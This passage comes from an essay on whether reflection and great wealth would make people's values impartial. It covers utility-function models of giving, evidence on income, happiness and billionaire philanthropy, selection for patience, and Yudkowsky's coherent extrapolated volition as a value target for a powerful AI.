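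How far people defer seems to depend on how well they understand the adviser. Carlsmith imagines a ghost of himself that can go anywhere and see every life up close, but is not much cleverer than he is. He would be inclined to listen if the ghost told him not to do something, but he would trust it less and less if it made copies of itself, redesigned its mind and built a civilisation he could no longer understand. He came to see such idealized selves as advisers, and thought it was up to him which to follow.

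A ghost of Anna would have watched children die of diseases that cost a few dollars to prevent, and it would probably tell her to give away much more of her money. But it would also have watched her son grow up, and it would have little apparent reason to tell her to love him less. People most trust versions of themselves that still resemble them, and those versions are likely to have kept much of their partiality.

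Anna could still become fully impartial in small steps. She might trust a slightly wiser self, who trusts one slightly wiser still, and so on until the last gives her son no special weight. Each self would approve of the next, but the original Anna would be horrified by the last. Whether she becomes fully impartial depends on whether she compares each new self with the previous one or with her original self, and she has to make that choice before she starts reflecting.

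## Could impartial values come to dominate while selfish ones remain?

Anna may always give her son special weight, but strangers could still end up with most of her money. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill set out an argument that great wealth would have this effect on almost anyone who cares about strangers at all. As people get richer, each extra dollar they spend on themselves benefits them less, while each extra dollar they give to strangers does about as much good as the last. Past some point, they would rather give away every additional dollar. Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI could make the people who control society's resources millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Even if these people cared only slightly about others, they might then use nearly all their resources to help them.

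### How a weak concern can take most of a fortune

In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill express the idea as a utility function, a formula for how good an outcome is by a person's own lights. It adds a selfish part, which rises more and more slowly, to an altruistic part, which rises in a straight line. A simple version for Anna would be:

*U* = ln(*c*) + *a* × *g*

Here *c* is what she spends on herself and her son, *g* is what she gives to strangers, and *a* is how much she values each dollar she gives. The natural logarithm, ln, rises steeply at first and then more slowly. An extra dollar spent on herself and her son adds about 1/*c* to her utility, and an extra dollar for strangers adds *a*. She therefore spends on herself and her son until 1/*c* falls to *a*, at *c* = 1/*a*.

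Suppose *a* is one ten-millionth. Anna will then spend up to $10 million at home and give away the rest. With $1 million she would give nothing, with $20 million half, with her actual $50 million 80%, and with $1 billion 99%. Her values are the same in every case. If she had once lived on $50,000, a dollar at home would have been worth 200 times as much to her as a dollar for strangers, and her friends might have thought she had no interest in charity.

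The strength of her concern matters less as she gets richer. If it were ten times weaker, she would keep $100 million, but she would still give away 90% of $1 billion. Her concern does have to be above zero, though. Bob has none, so he would never give anything.

Anna still wants more for herself at $10 million, because her utility from spending at home is logarithmic and has no upper limit. Doubling that spending adds about 0.69 to her utility whether she starts from $50,000 or $10 million. She gives the second $10 million away only because doing so adds 1. She would still like a bigger house, even though her spending at home has saturated. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how growth changes the incentives for conflict, similarly argues that even if two parties have logarithmic utility, each still has a strong incentive to try for 90% of a moderately larger stock of resources instead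 of half.

### Does giving keep its value?

The argument depends on the altruistic part of the formula being linear, which it nearly is for an ordinary donor. The economist David Friedman, in *More on Altruism*, imagines someone who gets a $10,000 raise and gives part of it to the Red Cross, which for simplicity hands out money to 10,000 people. An extra thousand dollars gives each of them ten cents. That is too little to change how much they would benefit from another ten cents, so the second thousand does almost as much good as the first.

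If a billionaire like Anna gave $990 million to the same 10,000 people, each would get $99,000, and the last dollar would do much less good than the first. She could look for more people to help, but if everyone as rich as she is did the same, they might eventually run out of people in serious need. In the formula, *a* would then fall, and if it halved, Anna would raise her spending at home from $10 million to $20 million. Whether she would ever run out of good uses for her money depends on her impartial values. She could run out if she wants only to meet the needs of people who already exist, but if she also thinks it good to create additional happy people, she could go on for as long as the resources lasted.

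People may also give for reasons that weaken quickly as they give more. In comments on the forum LessWrong, Mark Nau described consuming altruism for personal enjoyment, with each additional amount adding less enjoyment. Nau wrote that a "true" altruist would value the thousandth meal for a starving person as highly as the first, and that nobody behaves that way.

If Anna gives in this spirit, both parts of her formula are logarithmic:

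*U* = ln(*c*) + *b* × ln(*g*)

She will then give away a share *b* / (1 + *b*) of her money, however much she has. If *b* is one ninth, the share is 10%, so getting richer makes her gifts larger but doesn't change her priorities. For other people, the share could even fall with wealth. A man who only wants to feel that he has done his part might give $1,000 a year on a modest salary and $5,000 a year as a millionaire.

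### New things to buy

The selfish part of the formula may also be wrong, because what money can buy changes over time. The economist Philip Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society with only one consumption good, the horse. Economists there who measured how much people gain from consuming more would be measuring only how much they gain from more horses. They might conclude that a man with forty horses has little use for more wealth, but that would no longer be true once he could buy a piano or antibiotics.

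Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper in which Trammell argues that economic models that leave out new products overstate how far growth will lead people to switch from consumption to other goods. Giving to strangers is one alternative to consumption, so the same mistake would make the saturation argument look stronger than it is.

Suppose inventors come up with four new kinds of product, each meeting a separate want with its own logarithmic utility. Anna would now spend up to $10 million on each of the five kinds before giving anything away, so she would give away none of her $50 million. The table compares this with the earlier versions.

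| Anna's fortune | Share given if only her own wants diminish | Share given if she has five separate wants | Share given if both parts are logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| $20 million | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| $50 million | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 99% | 95% | 10% |

New products delay the shift toward helping strangers but prevent it only if they keep arriving as fast as fortunes grow. The last column is a bigger problem for the argument, and it fits the modest giving of today's billionaires better than the first column does. The 0% entries also understate how much people want strangers to be helped. A million people with $1 million each might all vote for a tax to fund that help, which would make it a moral public good.

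### Selfish wants with no diminishing returns

Some selfish preferences may be linear, meaning that twice as much is always twice as good. The years of bliss mentioned earlier are one example, and Moorhouse and MacAskill give several stranger ones. A person might want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more and more galaxies as collector's items, or want ever more shrines to his own image. Partial preferences can also be linear. Anna might think a thousand flourishing descendants would be twice as good as five hundred.

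To include such a want, we can add a third term to her formula:

*U* = ln(*c*) + *s* × *k* + *a* × *g*

*k* is what she spends on the linear want, and *s* is how much she values each dollar of it. After she has met her ordinary wants, she spends every further dollar on the linear want if *s* is larger than *a*, and on strangers if *a* is larger. A 1% difference is enough to determine whether strangers get almost everything or get nothing, even if she owns a galaxy. Two people whose feelings barely differ could therefore use enormous fortunes in opposite ways, which illustrates Carlsmith's concern that small differences in values can matter a great deal.

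A preference can even have increasing returns. For a collector who cares mainly about completing a set, the last coin may be worth more than the first hundred. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, including those whose returns increase.

We can't easily tell how common linear selfish wants would be. Nobody can buy a thousand extra years of life today, so current spending is little guide to whether people would want a second thousand as much as the first. Many might get bored. Reflection could also turn some of these wants into something close to altruism. A man who wants a million happy copies of himself already wants a million happy minds, and differs from an altruist mainly in insisting that they all be like him. A footnote in the Forethought essay raises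 the hope that people who reflected would stop caring about personal identity, which would make their motives look much more impartial. One reason to doubt this is that the Tibetan monks and nuns who denied that there is a lasting self would still keep the medicine.

### Wants that depend on rank

Moorhouse and MacAskill call goods like the rival art collections positional, because people value having more of them than others have. However rich everyone becomes, only one of ten parents can have the child who comes top of the class. If all ten spend twice as much on tutors, the children will probably finish in much the same order.

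Wealth can't satisfy such wants for everyone, but pursuing them doesn't necessarily use up everyone's money. Suppose two collectors each want the larger collection, and each values a dollar for strangers as Anna does, at one ten-millionth. If being ahead is worth 5 to each of them, neither should pay more than $50 million for it, because giving that money to strangers would also add 5. If each had a billion dollars, strangers would still get most of the money, though one collector would be disappointed.

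The outcome is much worse if each collector wants to be as *far* ahead as possible, and values each extra million dollars of lead as much as the last. If this linear desire is stronger than their concern for strangers, each will spend their whole fortune on it. After both have spent a billion dollars, neither is ahead and strangers have received nothing. Both would have done better to agree on a limit, if they could have trusted each other to keep to it.

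### Linear aims that are not altruistic

Even if selfish and partial wants saturate, the money left over may not go to impartial ends. A man who believes that each additional temple to his god is as good as the last might spend 99% of a fortune on temples. He isn't selfish, but he isn't weighing everyone's interests equally either. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that ideological preferences like his may saturate slowly or not at all, so great wealth would increase their influence as much as it would an altruist's.

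Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are at present about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, then about one in a hundred people with linear preferences would be an altruist, and the rest would have other aims. They say linear preferences may become more common because long reflection with AI advisers could lead more people to adopt linear views, and because great wealth could lead people to focus on whichever of their wants diminish most slowly, including selfish ones.

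Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a larger share of resources will probably go to altruistic ends, but that the argument gives no strong reason to expect most resources to. That seems right, because the formula makes impartial values dominate only when the altruistic part is the closest to linear in resources, and people can have many other aims that are just as linear.

### Selection for patience

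Paul Christiano's argument that influence will pass to patient people relies on compound growth, so it doesn't require anyone to run out of things to buy. Suppose that everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth, but patient people spend 1% of their wealth each year and everyone else spends 4%. Patient people's wealth then grows by 4% a year and everyone else's by 1%. If patient people start with 1% of all wealth, they will own about 16% after a century, 78% after two centuries and more than 98% after three. Christiano expected something similar in politics, because people who care what government will look like in a hundred years will work on that while others try to win victories now.

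Christiano also explained why this hasn't already happened. Animals, including humans, rarely plan backwards from distant goals. Parents can't pass their values on reliably, and a foundation that outlives its founder gradually drifts back toward the values of the people it can hire. Christiano thought machine intelligence could remove this obstacle by letting each generation choose the values of the next.

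The argument is a good reply to people who think that evolution must produce selfishness. As Christiano pointed out, someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. But for the same reason, selection for patience doesn't favour the first person over the second. Christiano predicted that self-concern would die off "at least for a narrow conception of personal identity". A person who counts copies or distant descendants as part of himself could be as patient as any altruist.

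Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that altruists may still have an advantage, because saving lets them help more people later. Someone who wants to enjoy life now lacks that motive. But they accept that a person can also be patient for selfish reasons or in the service of a mistaken ideology. Someone who expects to live for ten thousand years, for example, has a good selfish reason to save. In the experiments on impatience, students who felt more connected to their future selves were more willing to wait, so selection for patience might even favour people with strong and lasting self-concern.

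In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel describe a future in which patient investors come to dominate without being altruistic. They think that if AI automates all work, inequality will probably keep growing until the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors control all the galaxies. They draw on Thomas Piketty's observation that the fortunes of the rich tend to grow faster than those of the poor, partly because the rich save more, but more importantly because large fortunes earn higher returns, since wealth is cheaper to manage on a large scale. An altruist who gives most of her money away now loses both advantages. To compete, she would have to keep the money instead of helping people who need it today.

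The economist Robin Hanson also expects competition to favour those who plan far ahead. In the Overcoming Bias post *Long Views Are Coming*, he welcomes this because neglect of the future causes so many of today's problems, but warns that long-term planners may fight over where the future should go. In a later post, *Long Views Are Competitive*, he adds that people with longer aims have less freedom to do what they want. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and make art, while someone who cares about the next decade has to keep a job. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can expect to survive the year, but probably not several decades.

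Giving is a cost of this kind for an altruist. Her best strategy may be to act exactly like her selfish rivals until the competition ends, then spend her wealth on others. This works only if the competition ends and whoever then controls the money still wants what she wanted. *Shouldn't we expect that ultimately the only thing selected for is mostly caring about long run power?*, a forum post about AI systems, describes two ways for an agent to survive selection. It can have values that happen to help it survive, such as wanting power for its own sake, or it can plan well enough to gather power for the sake of something else. The post tentatively predicts that selection will act more on values early on and more on planning ability later. Impartial values could therefore disappear before anyone who held them was good enough at planning to protect them.

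Selection may also be too slow. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if people soon make the most important decisions about the future, and those decisions last, patient values won't have time to become dominant. In the example with 5% returns, patient people owned only a sixth of the world's wealth after a hundred years.

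## What do people do with money beyond their needs?

The formula that leads Anna to give away 80% of her fortune predicts that as people get richer, each extra dollar does less for them and they give away a growing share of what they have. The evidence is fairly good for the first prediction but poor for the second.

### How much is enough?

The psychologists Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they wanted in it. People might name a modest sum only because they dread the work or risk of getting more, so the researchers had participants choose among imaginary lotteries that all offered the same chance of winning (Bain 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion,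 enough at the time to make the winner the richest person in the world.

In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. Between 8% and 39% of people in each country took the $100 billion. Those who did tended to be young, live in cities, and value power, success and independence. They were no more common in poor countries than in rich ones.

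These answers suggest that most people's personal wants have a limit, but they fit less well with the other half of the saturation argument, that people will use the surplus to help others. Someone who chose $10 million turned down another $99.99 billion that they could have given away. Anna would have taken the top prize and given nearly all of it to strangers. Most participants apparently had no such use for the money, didn't think of it, or feared what a fortune that size would do to their lives. Greed alone does not explain why others took the top prize, since they were more likely to say they would use the money to help people, although they did not rank helping others any higher among their values.

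The prizes were imaginary, so people gave up nothing by answering modestly, and doing so may have made them feel good about themselves. People who have never had $10 million may also be wrong about how they would feel with it. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that wants grow as fast as incomes. He used an American survey, run between 1975 and 1991, that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. On average, people wanted about two more than they had, whatever their income.

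Easterlin had used only selected parts of a survey of 11,865 people, so Bain and Bongiorno analyzed the full survey in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*. They found that richer people had fewer unfulfilled wants and that many people had none. Someone who owns all ten goods on the survey's list could still want a yacht, so the list can't show that their wants have run out. But respondents also said whether they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average, and Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that only about half wanted either. That proportion rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the amount people feel is enough can change within a generation.

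### Income and happiness

People can also be wrong about whether more money would improve their lives, so psychologists have compared the happiness of people on different incomes. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to an American survey and reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at a household income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth disagreed in *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021). He prompted 33,391 working Americans on their phones, usually several times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment, and found that average happiness kept rising with income well beyond $200,000.

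Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found the plateau in Killingsworth's data, but only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. Their happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then barely changed, perhaps because money does little for grief or clinical depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this rise because their survey asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt happy during much of the previous day. Most people on high incomes said yes, so the survey could not distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy.

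On average, happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income. Killingsworth's example, quoted in Medical Xpress (2021), is that the gap in well-being between people earning $25,000 and $50,000 should be the same as the gap between people earning $100,000 and $200,000. In the 2023 paper, median happiness was about 5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, at $250,000 than at $15,000. That income difference is about four doublings, so we estimate that each doubling goes with about 1.2 points.

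Extra income has diminishing returns but no ceiling. An extra $10,000 a year goes with about 0.6 points for someone on $25,000 but less than 0.1 for someone on $200,000. Each doubling of income goes with another 1.2 points, however high the income already is. That doubling takes an extra $25,000 a year for someone on $25,000 and an extra $10 million a year for someone on $10 million.

The selfish half of Anna's formula has exactly this shape. But she gives money away only because she also cares a little about strangers, and we can't learn from happiness data whether most people do too.

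The data also don't prove that money causes the happiness, since cheerful people may earn more. High earners might also be happier because they have nicer jobs, but Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the Wharton business school, reports that higher pay went with more happiness outside work but not at work. In any case, the link is small. Killingsworth and colleagues put the correlation between income and average happiness at 0.09. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

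Ordinary surveys include too few rich people to show how life satisfaction changes at high levels of income or wealth. *The Happiness of Millionaires* notes that only 0.67% of respondents in one large panel study had incomes above $120,000. Killingsworth therefore compared his participants with two wealthy groups from earlier research, one of millionaires from around the world and one from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the wealthy groups rated their satisfaction with life at nearly 6 out of 7, while people on low incomes averaged just above 4. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

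Killingsworth warned that money alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The wealthy groups also rated only their lives as a whole, not how they felt from moment to moment. A billionaire may be satisfied because she built a successful company, or because she has more than nearly everyone else, an advantage that economic growth could not give to everybody.

### Ten thousand dollars to spend

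Few experiments on generosity involve large sums of money. In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) tracked what 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States did with $10,000 each, a gift from two wealthy donors. On average, recipients spent over $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. The researchers had expected people to be more generous if others were watching, so they asked half the recipients to report their spending on Twitter and the rest to keep it private. The two groups were about equally generous.

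The $6,400 is evidence against pure selfishness, but it could include a lot of spending on family and friends. The $1,700 is a better measure of concern for strangers. It is 17% of the money, which is a large share by the standards of ordinary life, but the design probably encouraged giving. Big Think reports that the team recruited people through TED's social media channels and that recipients had to spend everything within three months. They could not save the money, which is what rich people do with most of theirs. They had also just received a large gift from strangers, which may have made them more generous.

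*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* tested whether the share people give depends on how much money is at stake. Participants decided in advance how much of a €5, €100 or €1,000 lottery prize they would donate to charity. When the prize was larger, they promised more money but a smaller share. Promising the whole prize was the most common choice in earlier experiments of this kind, but nobody did so at high stakes. The €1,000 prize was roughly a month's pay for someone their age, and people still promised about 20% of it. The number who split the prize equally hardly changed with its size.

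Anna's formula does not predict this pattern. A thousand euros barely changes what a person can afford over a lifetime, so each of those euros is worth about the same to her. If her concern for strangers is linear, she should give all of the money or none, depending on whether she values a euro more for herself or for them. People who give a fifth or a half seem to follow a sense of what is fair or decent, and a rule like that produces a stable share rather than one that climbs toward 100%.

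### Do richer people give more?

Psychologists have two theories about class and generosity. One is that poorer people help more, because they depend on their neighbours in hard times and learn to return favours. The other is that richer people help more, because they give up less by helping. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, noted that psychologists had recently found support for the first theory, while researchers in other fields had mostly found that helping either rose with class or was highest in the top and bottom classes.

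The largest review so far, *Social class and prosociality* (2025), combined 471 studies with over 2.3 million people in 60 societies. People of higher class were more helpful and generous, but the correlation was only 0.065, so class accounted for less than half a percent of the variation between people. The correlation was 0.079 for behaviour that required giving something up and 0.039 for stated intentions. In *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, Wu (2025) takes this to mean that the classes differ mainly in what they can afford to do, and may have much the same basic goals. NDTV's *Can Money Buy Morality?* (2025) describes another 2025 study, of over 80,000 people in 76 countries, which also found that richer people were modestly more generous.

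The review also found that the correlation was 0.065 when other people could see the behaviour and 0.016 when they could not. Few of the studies compared the two, but the result suggests that richer people's extra generosity is partly for show. Publicity made no difference to the generosity of the people who received $10,000, who were mostly not rich and had no social status to maintain.

The saturation argument is about the share people give, so even a strong correlation would not have confirmed it. A lawyer who earns ten times as much as her cleaner and gives three times as much to charity gives a smaller share of her income. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill think that within rich countries the link between wealth and the share people give is very weak and may even be negative.

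### What billionaires give

If anyone has run out of personal uses for money, billionaires have. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimated how much of their potential income they give away:

1. Billionaires owned about $16 trillion in total.
2. A real return of 5% would give them $800 billion a year without touching the principal.
3. They gave away about $50 billion a year.
4. $50 billion is about 6% of $800 billion.

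The third figure is the least certain because nobody counts billionaires' gifts worldwide. According to a footnote in the Forethought essay, people with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires held about a quarter of that group's wealth, so if they gave in proportion to their wealth, they gave between $40 billion and $50 billion.

The wealth figure is now out of date. Forbes (2026) counted 3,428 billionaires in March 2026, worth $20.1 trillion. Imberg and Shaban (2026), in *Billionaire Census 2026*, counted 3,795 billionaires with $15.1 trillion in 2025. Giving has probably risen too. According to Fortune (2026), the 50 biggest American donors gave $22.4 billion in 2025, up 35% from $16.6 billion the year before. The table shows what share of a 5% return on their wealth billionaires would be giving under each count, first if they still give $50 billion and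 then if their giving has also grown by 35%, to about $67 billion.

| Count of billionaire wealth | 5% return | Share given, at $50 billion | Share given, at $67 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imberg and Shaban, $15.1 trillion | $755 billion | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| Forbes, $20.1 trillion | $1,005 billion | 5.0% | 6.7% |

So the estimate still roughly holds, at between 5% and 9%. But billionaires have recently made much more than a 5% return. By Forbes's count, their wealth grew by $4 trillion in a year, partly because new people joined the list. $67 billion is less than 2% of that increase.

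Giving also varies widely around the average. MacKenzie Scott, who received Amazon shares in her divorce from Jeff Bezos, gave away $7.2 billion in 2025. She can't be on the list of 50, because Michael Bloomberg came first with a little over $4 billion. The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers* puts the lifetime giving of the 25 leading American donors at $275 billion by the end of 2025, $34 billion more than a year earlier. The $275 billion was 14% of their wealth, so they own about $2 trillion. If the same people gave all of the extra $34 billion, they gave away about a third of what a 5% return on their wealth would bring in. A few very rich people therefore account for much of the total, and most of the others must give very little.

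Even for these 25 donors, giving has not kept up with wealth. The 14% was the lowest share since 2021, despite the extra $34 billion. Scott has given away more than $26 billion but, according to Fortune (2026), is still worth nearly $37 billion because her Amazon shares keep rising.

### Where the rest goes

Billionaires keep most of the remaining money rather than spending it on themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that gifts make up 20% to 50% of billionaires' spending. If so, billionaires spend $100 billion to $250 billion in total, including the $50 billion they give, and keep at least $550 billion of the $800 billion their wealth could earn. Their personal spending appears to have saturated, as the argument predicts. But they mainly use the surplus to own more, and whether that counts against the argument depends on why they keep it.

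Some wealthy people may be waiting so that they can give more later. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill discusses whether large donors should wait until AI systems can do much of the work that grants now pay people to do. Donors' values may drift while they save, so that they never give the money, but they could guard against this by handing it irrevocably to an independent foundation. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that giving now creates better opportunities to give over the next few years. InvestmentNews' *Wealthy donors stay the course on giving* reports that the founders of the AI company Anthropic have signalled that they will give away a large share of their recently made fortunes. Pledges like this will eventually show whether people who delay giving do give later.

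Billionaires are 71 years old on average, so many of those who are waiting will soon have to decide in their wills. Imberg and Shaban expect $6.6 trillion of billionaire wealth to change hands over the next decade, with almost 5,000 spouses and adult children inheriting a sizeable share. North Americans hold 45% of billionaire wealth, so if they pass on a proportionate part of the $6.6 trillion, they will leave about $300 billion a year. All Americans together left $62 billion to charity in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), so even if every charitable bequest in the United States came from a billionaire, charities would get only about a fifth of what North American billionaires leave. Some billionaires give to foundations while they are alive, which makes their charitable bequests smaller. Still, heirs who were already rich will probably receive far more than they could need, so partial values seem to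 saturate much later than the needs of the people they favour.

Another reason to keep money is to keep control of a company. Imberg and Shaban note that a large part of billionaire wealth is typically in company shares, and a founder who gives away enough of her shares will lose the power to run her firm. This would explain why, as ProPakistani (2026) reports from the Forbes rankings, people who did not found the companies behind their fortunes often give faster and with fewer conditions. Scott is an example. Many donors also keep some control by giving to their own family foundations, which by law need to pay out only 5% of their money each year. Tax returns don't show whether a founder wants control because she thinks her company does more good than a charity would or simply because she likes power.

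Some rich people also keep their money to protect their rank. Newspapers publish lists of the richest people every year, and anyone who gives away half a fortune drops down the list. Some billionaires doubt that charities would use the money well. Others may want poverty to end but hope that somebody else will pay for it. People with these last two reasons may care about strangers more than their giving suggests, whereas those who keep money for rank or power have another use for every additional dollar they could give to strangers.

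### Which formula fits?

A logarithmic utility function fits personal spending well. Happiness rises with the logarithm of money as far up as anyone has measured, and billionaires consume only a small part of what they could.

The linear half of Anna's formula fits badly because it predicts that people who can already buy whatever they like will give away nearly everything else, and most billionaires don't. If both halves were logarithmic, the formula would predict that people give a roughly constant share, which is closer to the facts. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, about 2% of the country's GDP (Fortune, 2026). Billionaires give perhaps 5% to 9% of a much larger potential income per person. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, but the share evidently rises slowly, if at all, across a very wide range of wealth. To describe billionaires, the formula also needs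 a third term for owning and controlling wealth, with returns that diminish very slowly. A small minority, including Scott, behave more as the original formula predicts.

This conclusion could change if people later give away what they are saving now. It is also risky to extrapolate to people millions or billions of times richer than anyone today. A billionfold increase in income is about 30 doublings, which at 1.2 points each would add 36 points of happiness. Anyone who already scores above 64 would pass the 100-point maximum, so either each doubling must eventually add less, or people must come to mean something different by the top score. Billionaires are also a poor sample of humanity. Only 8% inherited their whole fortune, and most of the rest got rich by continuing to accumulate long after they had enough. If growth made everyone that rich, most people would resemble the majority in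 the lottery survey, who said that $10 million would be enough. They might hoard less than billionaires do, but they also showed little sign of wanting billions to give away.

Much longer lives could delay giving to strangers. At present, rich people have to leave their money to somebody when they die, and some choose strangers. A person who expected to live for ten thousand years could put off that choice almost indefinitely.

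## If partial values remain, can people still agree?

People who keep favouring themselves and their families will not share all their aims, however long they live or think. They may still be able to agree on what to do, which is different from agreeing on what is good. Bob and Sally could hold the same theory of value and still fight over a dose of medicine, while two fathers who each care most about their own daughter can both vote for a crossing guard outside the school.

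### Acting where wishes agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that when people want different things, a very powerful AI should predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those predicted wishes agreed.

A person's volition, in this sense, can differ from their decision. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B, so an AI that handed him box A would not be helping him. An extrapolated volition is a version of a person's idealized values. Different people's extrapolated volitions cohere where many of them strongly agree and few strongly disagree.

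Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so he did not mean this as a majority vote. He also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake. But it should probably stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He soon came to see these rules as provisional, because he wanted people's idealized wishes to be able to replace the whole procedure with something better.

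Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, adds an example. Nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, even after learning much more, but they might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should therefore protect people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of topping.

Many selfish wishes would be like the pizza toppings. The AI would find that people disagree about whether Bob or Sally should get the only dose of medicine but agree that someone should make more. If that were impossible, the AI would need a fair way to choose. Arbital suggests something like tossing a coin when two people like different juices and only one kind is available.

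Yudkowsky also considered a man called Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world. Yudkowsky replied that he would delete the speaker's name from any advice before looking at it. Dennis then couldn't recommend giving the world to Dennis, and "give it to whoever asks" would not serve him. As with a veil of ignorance, even a thoroughly selfish person might back a procedure that counts everybody, because it is the best he can get without naming himself.

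People could still disagree about how much each person should count. A commenter on Arbital's page imagines a rich woman who wants to weight people by their present influence, and a mother of many children who wants future generations to count. The commenter argues that if the aim is to avoid conflict, everyone needs enough influence to have no reason to break the agreement. Counting everyone equally would greatly reduce the influence of investors and regulators, who might refuse to agree.

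### When the victims have no vote

Yudkowsky worried more about what selfish people might agree on. Suppose only 20% of people would still care about kindness after reflection. The other 80% wouldn't vote to make themselves miserable, but they might let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings, because no voter would be among the victims. They might also exclude the kinder 20% from later decisions.

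He called this a real possibility but refused to build in a rule against it, because programmers who corrected the result to suit themselves would be taking over the world. He allowed them only an off switch. A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, but not change any details.

Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI would work out everyone's coherent wishes, then check whether the result was too horrible by the idealized wishes of the project's contributors. If it was, the AI would start again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore everyone else if it had unchecked power. Anyone who objected would have a weak case, because the excluded part of them would have treated others the same way. The safeguard removes only the most ruthless selfishness, so Anna, who puts her son first but would not ignore everyone else,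 would still count in full.

### Are humans a danger to one another?

Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that people's idealized wishes overlap enough to be useful. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* draws a reason to doubt this from Yudkowsky's own arguments about AI. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile. A powerful AI with all of our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one excellent experience, repeated forever. AI researchers often use a universe full of paperclips as an example of this kind of worthless outcome.

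Carlsmith asked why the same argument would not apply between humans. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Two sets of values that agree in everyday situations can favour very different outcomes in extreme ones.
2. An agent powerful enough to rearrange everything would choose the outcome that its own values rank highest, which would probably be extreme.
3. That outcome could be nearly worthless according to slightly different values.
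4. People's values differ at least slightly, and reflection may not remove the differences.
5. Therefore a future chosen by one all-powerful human could be nearly worthless to everyone else.

The first step is the easiest to accept. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through several stations and then separate. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism might recommend a universe full of rats on heroin, and religion might recommend an eternity of singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even among utilitarians, those who want as much happiness as possible would fill the universe with bliss, while those who care only about preventing suffering might prefer it empty.

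Selfish and partial values make the problem easier to see, because a universe arranged entirely for Bob would be worthless to a selfish Sally. Groups that favour their own members could have the same problem.

Carlsmith did not endorse the conclusion, and thinks a great many humans would produce something much better than paperclips. He argued that anyone who expects human values to pass a test that AI values fail needs to explain why. The researcher Katja Grace has questioned how fragile values are, since Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole ingredient. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but computer programs that learn to draw faces, and get them slightly wrong, don't usually leave off the nose. The third step of the argument therefore depends on *how* two people's values differ, not just on whether they differ.

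### Could an AI's values saturate too?

Saturation would make a powerful human less dangerous. If Bob wanted only a few palaces and a very long life, he could rule the galaxy and leave nearly all of it to others. Carlsmith asked in passing whether designers could make an AI's values saturate too. An AI that wanted only a million paperclips could get them from a single factory.

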